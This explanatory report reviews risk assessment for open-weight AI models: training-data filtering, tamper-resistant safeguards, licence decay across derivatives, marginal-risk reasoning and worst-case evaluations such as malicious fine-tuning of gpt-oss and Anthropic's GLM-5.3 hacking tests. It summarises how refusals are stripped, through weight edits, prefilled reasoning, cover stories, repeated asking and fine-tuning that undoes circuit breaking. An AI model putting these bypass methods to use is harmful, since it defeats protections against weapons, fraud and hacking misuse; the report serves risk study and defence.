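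The researchers had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects. A simple program then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checked those of the remaining documents that were in the data for the last stage of training, and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the extra computation is not a major obstacle.

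Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues tested them with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this set, against 25% for guessing. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that never presented the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

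The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the best defences applied after training could withstand. (Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of text.) Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on dangerous subjects.

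A defense that lasts ten thousand training steps is far from permanent. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on would be harder. The question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. That argument is reasonable for amateurs but weaker for a state laboratory, which may already have such material.

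#### Material supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

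Many AI systems can now search the web, so a model may find material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the material, a person could too, so the model adds little. That depends on how much skill the search takes. Human experts find and interpret technical material better than novices do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant in the filtered subject even with a search engine, but the paper reports no known direct test of this in large models.

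#### Where filtering works

The experiment used small text-only models without the usual training to follow instructions, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. It measured factual recall in one field. Larger models may learn more from the small amounts of material that a filter misses, and OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than inclinations. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so removing them keeps the model from learning it. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. Hacking is a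 harder case because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, and researchers do not yet know whether filtering can hinder attackers without hindering defenders too.

A risk assessor can therefore treat filtering as some protection against misuse that depends on specialised scientific knowledge, if the developer says what it removed and how it checked. Filtering should count as little protection against fraud, harassment or sexual imagery of real people.

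### Safeguards built to resist alteration

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards in a finished model harder to remove. Some use "unlearning" to try to suppress particular knowledge the model has already acquired. Others train the model against simulated attempts to alter it.

The results depend heavily on who does the testing. Inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the figure of several hundred steps and treats curating training data as the state of the art. The 10,000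 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are not directly comparable with that figure, because they come from the paper's own attacks, and it acknowledges that other attacks might work better.

In early 2026, researchers still had no agreed way to compare such defences. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each group chooses its own attacks and measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards as a key gap in the evidence. Tse and colleagues (November 2026) still describe robust resistance to tampering as difficult to achieve. They mention a newer idea, shown only at small scale, in which a developer trains selected abilities into separate modules and leaves those modules out of the published files.

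There is also little sign that developers use the existing methods for training models to resist alteration. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compared the safety reporting for ten popular models and found no mention of such training for any of them. Some developers may have done it without saying so, but an assessor cannot give credit for an undisclosed safeguard.

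### Whether use restrictions reach derivatives

A developer can also attach conditions to a model. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that these restrictions are generally meant to apply to derivatives too. BLOOM has such a licence. Meta's Llama licences incorporate a list of forbidden uses, and some other developers publish a separate acceptable use policy.

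*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found that 21.2% had an acceptable use policy and 61.4% had a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows practically any use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also publishes a usage policy on its website, which the model cards don't mention. A user who reads only the card and the licence would reasonably conclude that there are no restrictions.

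A developer's restrictions pass to derivatives only if each publisher in turn restates them. Fine-tuning carries a model's abilities into the new weights, but it doesn't copy the licence. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much gets lost. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used model cards, tags and names to work out which had come from which. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and 133,812 descendants within ten steps. They then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on use, and it agreed with human-checked labels on 95% of a sample of 200 licences.

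The evidence of restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. On that curve, the share of descendants that still show a restriction *h* steps from the original is:

share = 0.5^(*h* / 1.31)

This comes to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. In the invented chain, the customer-service model is one step from the original and the laptop version is two steps from it.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information what restrictions, if any, applied to a model. They counted a model as auditable even if its licence contradicted an ancestor's, because an outsider could at least see the contradiction. A model failed if it had no clear licence of its own or if the evidence for any of its ancestors was missing. Only 38% of models one step from the original passed. The share rose above half at some points over the next three steps, then fell to 26%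 at six steps and 9% at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share drops below their 20% cut-off there. The term makes the situation sound better than it is, because most descendants are within the first few steps, and an outsider could not tell what restrictions applied to most models even one step from the original.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where packages declare in machine-readable form which other packages they depend on. When they started from packages with strict licences, average strictness fell by about half after one dependency step and then levelled off. The comparison is loose because it measures the strictness of software licences, not ethical restrictions. Still, it suggests that openness alone does not make the information disappear.

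They also simulated some remedies. Making unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' restrictions didn't change the horizon when the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of them, partly because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor. Requiring every publisher to declare a licence worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps when applied to half of the unlabelled models and to 19.8 when applied to three-quarters. But the simulation assigned a restrictive licence wherever there was nothing to inherit, which gives the auditor an answer but doesn't recover what the original developer intended.

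More restrictions disappear when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by putting the application under a permissive licence.

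### What a licence can enforce

These studies measure what people can see. A legal obligation can still apply when its label is missing, and seeing a label doesn't prove that a court would enforce the terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

An open licence normally relies on copyright. Because the owner can forbid copying, it can also allow copying on conditions. But copyright protects human expression, and model weights are numbers that a machine has computed. Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. If they are right, a developer can't use copyright to forbid copying, and its licence conditions lose their usual legal basis.

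A developer could rely on contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" before a gated download has probably made a contract, but anyone who gets the file from that person has not. US courts have also generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises rights holders to back up a licence with contracts or gated access, which helps with the first recipient but mostly not with later ones.

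Even with a valid contract, the developer would have to discover the breach, and it can no longer see how people use the model. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. The only enforcement they found was account suspension, which works only when the user still depends on the company's servers. Stable Diffusion's terms, for example, forbid using it to harass people, but many have used it to make fake sexual images of real women without its developers suing them.

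Responsible-use licences show well-meaning users what the developer considers dangerous, and a company with a legal department will probably follow them in case they turn out to be binding. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that such licences can express expectations but cannot govern downstream harm on their own. They might justify a somewhat lower risk estimate for careless use by businesses, but not for misuse by a determined abuser.

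Stronger private enforcement would also have a drawback. Henderson and Lemley warn that broad terms discourage good-faith research, including the outside testing that is supposed to be one of the main benefits of openness. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are illegal and public authorities to prosecute them. The San Francisco City Attorney took this approach in August 2024, suing the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city sued under California's law on unfair business practices, so its case did not depend on whether the operators had accepted a model licence.

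## How much risk does an open release add to what already exists?

The invented voice-cloning calculation gave the total loss after a release, including losses that fraudsters would have caused with other tools. The marginal risk leaves those losses out:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Only one of the two situations ever happens, so an assessor always has to estimate the other.

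In another invented case, 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of bank fraud. Twenty of them could do it with the tools they already have, and 26 could do it with a new open-weight model. Banks are about to introduce checks that will stop half of these frauds, whichever tool the fraudster uses.

- Without the release: 20 × 0.5 = 10 frauds
- With the release: 26 × 0.5 = 13 frauds
- Marginal risk: 13 − 10 = 3 frauds

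Ten of the 13 frauds after the release would have happened without it, so attributing all 13 to the model would overstate its effect.

The answer depends heavily on what we assume about the checks. If they catch only the older methods, 26 frauds succeed with the release and 10 without it, so the release adds 16. If the banks introduce the checks only because the release alarmed them, 13 frauds succeed with the release and 20 without it, so the release prevents 7. Anyone who reports a marginal risk should therefore say which defences would exist without the release and whether they work against the new model.

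### The six steps of the Kapoor framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapts threat modelling from computer security into a procedure for estimating marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what already exists. (Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many different tasks.) The US telecommunications agency NTIA also used marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights.

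The procedure deals with one kind of deliberate misuse at a time. One of the cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through is the making of sexual images of real people without their consent:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
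2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of a Telegram bot built on older machine-learning techniques had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the defences that already exist. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones. The software for making them had already spread too widely to contain.
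4. Look for evidence of what open models add. People can fine-tune an open image model to produce sexual images of one particular person, and after that even a beginner can use it, which is not true of Photoshop. Closed image models have guardrails against this, while users of open ones can easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Some of these models run on an iPhone, so nobody can keep them out of circulation. Authorities and platforms could still crack down on models tailored to this purpose, and on the images themselves.
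6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released, and they can move to small or encrypted services that nobody moderates.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here and that defence looked hard.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair them. The rating assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

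That was in February 2024, and open models have become much better at hacking since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The code for a Firefox security fix can become public before the update reaches users, and attackers can study it to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment doesn't measure marginal risk, because researchers ran it and a closed model might have done just as well. But an assessor could no longer rely on the 2024 rating without repeating the analysis.

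### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams and sexual images of adults and of children. They found six incomplete. In most cases, the researchers had not clearly assessed how much open models added to an existing danger. For instance, one group had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet.

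An incomplete study can still be correct. Kapoor and colleagues say only that these studies do not, on their own, show that open models increase the risk to society. They also think the omissions explain why the debate has been so heated. A researcher who describes a frightening threat can seem to contradict one who describes strong existing defences when the two have analysed different steps.

Most of these comparisons have yet to be made. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how much risk open-weight models add relative to closed ones among its open uncertainties.

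With so little evidence, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments consider further intervention once research has shown a significant marginal risk, partly because open developers could not follow some rules. In practice, that standard favours release, since hardly anyone has done the research. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

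Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a more cautious case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agree that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but they worry that some highly capable models in the near future could do such extreme harm that the risks of open-sourcing them would outweigh the benefits. They argue that developers should not open-source such models, at least initially, and should look for other ways to provide the same benefits. On this view, a lack of evidence of harm is not enough to justify publishing a model, and the developer needs good grounds for thinking that it is safe.

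Kapoor and colleagues reply in part that the misuses Seger and colleagues describe, such as phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure, already happen without open models. This is a good answer for harms that are frequent and limited. If an open model turns out to increase phishing, evidence will accumulate, mail providers can adjust their filters, and the next developer can take the result into account. The answer is weaker for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence of marginal risk could be an attack that kills a great many people. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the six-step framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover misuses nobody has thought of yet, both of which a developer needs to consider.

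### How the baseline decides the answer

To estimate the risk without a release, an assessor has to decide what people would use instead. The choice of this baseline can change the result severalfold. Suppose researchers had tested the 1,000 would-be fraudsters with one kind of tool at a time (the figures are again invented). In every row, 26 people could commit the fraud with the new model, and the banks' checks stop half.

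| What the fraudsters would use instead | How many could commit the fraud | Frauds the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 8 | 9 |
| Closed models with their safeguards | 12 | 7 |
| Earlier open models | 18 | 4 |
| Whichever of these works best for them | 20 | 3 |

All four results are arithmetically correct, but only the last measures the effect of the release, because real fraudsters can choose their tools. A critic who wanted a large number could compare the model with web search and get a result three times as high.

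Web search is a reasonable baseline for testing whether language models in general make a danger worse. It was also a reasonable baseline for a new open model when there were few good models to download. Now there are many, so a study that compares a new open model with web search alone attributes to it everything that earlier models could already do.

Closed models are harder to use as a baseline because the result depends on how well their safeguards work. An open model with the same abilities adds a lot of risk if those safeguards are strong, but little if anyone can get around them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper bound on what an adversary could get from a closed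 model, and against three open-weight models from other developers. Because the o3 baseline may overstate the existing risk, comparing gpt-oss with it gives a lower bound on the risk the release adds.

A developer may also be choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering it through an API. People will get the model's abilities either way, so the developer needs to compare the two releases directly. The marginal risk of publishing the weights would come from losing the developer's controls and from any difference in price and reach.

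### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an open release adds to what closed models can already do depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model trails closed models by about three months in general ability, as measured by an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

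Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are mostly longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3. The two ranges overlap and come from different models and tests, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

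There are several reasons why the figures differ, apart from real changes over time.

How far an open model lags behind closed ones depends on the type of task, even within one field. AISI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 70 short exercises such as finding a flaw in a website, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, including one attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

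Open models can trail by less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 in hacking, a lag of about six months in general ability and four in hacking. Epoch AI's averages show the opposite pattern. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a lag in general ability two to three months shorter than Barry's figure for hacking.

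The choice of tests can affect the measured lag as much as the field does. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make it look better than it is. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests understate the lag. The public and private tests also measure different abilities, which may explain some of the difference.

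The date of the comparison also affects the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Raschka's figure is for the best open model on one day, while Edwards and Emberson's four months is an average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, though Mozilla advocates open models.

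All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence. Comparing public models is still usually the right way to assess marginal risk, because people who want to misuse a model cannot use an unreleased one unless they steal it, as a state or criminal group might.

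#### What a lag of a few months means

The marginal risk of an open model depends on more than how far it lags behind closed models in ability. An open model that only matches what closed models could do four months ago can still add risk, because its users can remove the safeguards and nobody monitors their use for abuse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

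Lower prices could also add marginal risk. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable on these attacks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, discusses what might happen without that time in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He had argued that if Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had been openly available in April 2026, the result would have looked more like an acceleration of risk than a step change.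 His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, with little public harm in the first month or so. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, he wrote that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

A month is a short time to look for harm, and successful attackers have good reasons to hide their success. Defenders had also been able to prepare with closed models for several months before GLM-5.3 arrived, which they could not have done if Mythos had been released openly in April. GLM-5.3's quiet first month is therefore better evidence about open releases that trail closed models than about one that matches or overtakes them.

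Lambert's distinction is still useful for estimating marginal risk. If another developer would have published an equally capable open model four months later, the release adds four months of harm, after which the situation is much the same as it would have been without it. An assessor who treats the harm as permanent will overestimate the effect of that one decision. But every developer in turn could use the same reasoning to discount the harm from its own release.

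### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer has to justify only the risk its own release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk can rise substantially in this way even if the marginal risk of every release looks acceptable.

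Suppose that five developers release models one after another, that each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last, and that everyone regards 10% as tolerable. If the risk was 100 at the start, it goes to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

The risk has risen by 61%, although no one ever decided that such a rise was acceptable. One reckless release can also make later ones look harmless, because once a dangerous model has been published, a second model with the same abilities adds very little risk and would pass a test based only on marginal risk.

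The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not answer this objection, but the Kapoor framework answers most of it. Its fifth step is to assess how defences will change, whereas the calculation above assumes that they stay the same. If better defences removed 10% of the risk after each release, each round would multiply the risk by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after five releases it would be about 5% lower than at the start. Whether defences keep up depends on the type of misuse. Software companies can repair flaws, and AI helps them find those flaws faster. Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable remedy for sexual images of real people, so the objection is stronger for that misuse.

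The framework's fourth step also allows baselines other than the present situation. An assessor could compare each new model both with what exists on the day of release and with what existed on a fixed earlier date. The fifth release in the example would then have two figures, 10% and 61%. The 10% figure is right for judging what that developer's decision changes, since withholding the fifth model would not undo the previous four. A government can use the 61% figure to see how much the danger has grown and whether defences need more money. No single developer controls the total, so any limit on it would have to come from a government or from an agreement among developers.

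Risk is hard to estimate against either baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that predicting how a system will raise or lower risk after release is complex because so much depends on context. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made on the day of release doesn't show how much harm the model could cause later. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. If users can still get past such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. They recommend that developers specify in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

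## How is the worst case estimated before weights are published?

To work out what a release adds, an assessor first needs to know what people could do with the new model. Testing the version that the developer plans to publish gives only a lower bound, because people can alter the model after they download it. An abuser who finds the released version good enough will use it as it is, and one who doesn't will look for a better version:

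ability of the released version ≤ ability of the best version tested ≤ ability of the best version anyone could make

In a worst-case evaluation, the developer takes the role of an attacker, alters its own model to make it as dangerous as it can, and measures the result. This brings the measured risk closer to the true worst case, but the two are equal only if the developer has thought of everything an attacker might do.

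Tse and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models have to reason about a distribution of possible variants instead of one deployed system. The alterations they list include fine-tuning the model, editing its weights directly, compressing it, merging it with another model and training a second model to imitate it. They consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release.

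Nobody can test every possible derivative, and which ones matter depends on the harm. For accidents, an assessor should look at the derivatives people are most likely to use, such as the customer-service version of the 8-billion-parameter model. For deliberate misuse, the most dangerous derivative matters more, even if it is rare, because its maker can publish it.

### The gap between a model with and without its safeguards

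The simplest worst-case test is to remove a model's refusals and see what changes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides free software for doing this. The researchers tried it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

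They wanted to measure each model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The direct way would be to ask for help with real attacks and have experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × share of related but harmless questions it answers correctly

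The safety gap is the difference between this figure with the safeguards removed and the same figure with them in place.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology. After Dombrowski and colleagues had removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Scores on the harmless biology questions hardly moved, so the refusals had only hidden the knowledge. Those scores went from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Taking compliance of 5% before and 95% after for both models, which is a simplification, the gaps are:

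- 1 billion parameters: 0.95 × 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50
- 405 billion parameters: 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77

Removing refusals exposes more knowledge in the bigger model because it has more to expose. Qwen showed the same pattern. With the safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was about as safe as the smallest.

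The measure probably makes small models look more dangerous than they are. The biology questions come from the same public set that O'Brien and colleagues used, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that knew no biology but always chose the longest answer and complied with 95% of requests would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.44. Most of the smallest Llama's score could therefore come from guesswork, in which case real danger grows faster with model size than the scores do.

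Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, multiplying the two rates overstates what they can do. The study covered only two model families, both with fairly ordinary safety training. The gap measures how much the refusals blocked, but not how much harm a person could do with the answers.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be better at something harmful, because an abuser might do both. The researchers call this malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

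The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used the training methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and focused on two dangers, biological weapons and hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

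#### Biology

The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, to use a web browser well and to answer specialist biology questions. They then gave it four tests of skills that someone making a biological weapon would need, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves.

The altered model improved a lot on many of the tests. On one set of questions that called for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model beat the experts' score. The altered model still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

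The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the four tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

gpt-oss usually scored slightly higher than other open-weight models. This lead may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the other models, and an attacker could have improved DeepSeek's model too. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss when neither had a browser.

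#### Hacking

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. The model then did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and it still did worse than o3. In simulations of whole computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

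The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from problems such as giving up too early, running out of time and mishandling its tools. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

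#### How the results bore on the release

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" threshold, which in biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, and the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 on average. The researchers also thought the release would add little to what other open models could do, so the case for publishing was based on both absolute and marginal risk.

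The first part of that case is firmer, because OpenAI had defined the High threshold in advance. The paper sets no limit on how large an increase in marginal risk would have been acceptable, so "small" is the judgement of a company that wanted to release the model. Still, OpenAI published results that critics could use against it, including the tests on which gpt-oss beat every other open model. Outsiders can also repeat the comparison, since the weights are public.

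### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

By the autumn of 2026, the best open-weight models were much better at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic about a month after its weights came out. This was too late to inform the release, but it shows what a worst-case evaluation of a strong model can find.

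*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests of three ways to get round the model's refusals in a simulated setting. A cover story about an authorised security exercise worked in 64% of attempts, writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%, and editing the weights worked in 100%. None of these attacks worked on Claude, but only the cover story tested Claude's own resistance, because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users write the start of Claude's reasoning or edit its weights.

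Editing GLM-5.3's weights took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edit reduced the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of performance on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

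#### What a 12% success rate means

Anthropic also measured how well GLM-5.3 could attack a web browser. In the test, ExploitBench, the model has to turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages, into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56, or 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

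An open-weight model could sometimes do the whole job by itself, at about the same rate as a model that Anthropic had restricted because of this ability. A twelve per cent success rate can be enough for an attacker working on a private copy of the browser, who can discard the failures and needs only one success.

Attacks on real people would not necessarily succeed one time in eight, because the flaws were already known and a browser with the latest updates would no longer have them. Chrome also isolates V8 from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who has taken over V8 normally needs at least one more flaw to reach a user's files.

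Nor does the rate alone tell us how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose that every flaw gave GLM-5.3 the same chance and that each attempt was independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then be:

1 − (360/410)^10 ≈ 0.73

But the result would also be 12% if the model always succeeded on about one flaw in eight and never on the others. Ten attempts would then succeed on no more flaws than one attempt would. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and an assessor needs the results for each flaw to find out where.

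The method of counting makes an even bigger difference. CAISI gives partial credit for the milestones a model reaches on the way to a working attack, and it takes the best of three attempts. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, against 100% for the best American result. Z.AI's own score for the model was 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The scores for GLM-5.3 don't contradict each other, but someone who knew only one of them could form a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

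GLM-5.3 also looked weaker on ExploitGym, a broader test that, according to Anthropic, uses 898 flaws from many different programs, all since repaired. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 9.4% and the best American model at 44.4%. "Almost as good as Mythos" is therefore a poor description of GLM-5.3's general hacking ability, though it fairly describes one result compared with one older version of Mythos.

Two less formal trials may be more worrying than any of the percentages. In one, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In the other, a smaller version of the model built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's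 prices. These are single successes under expert supervision, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

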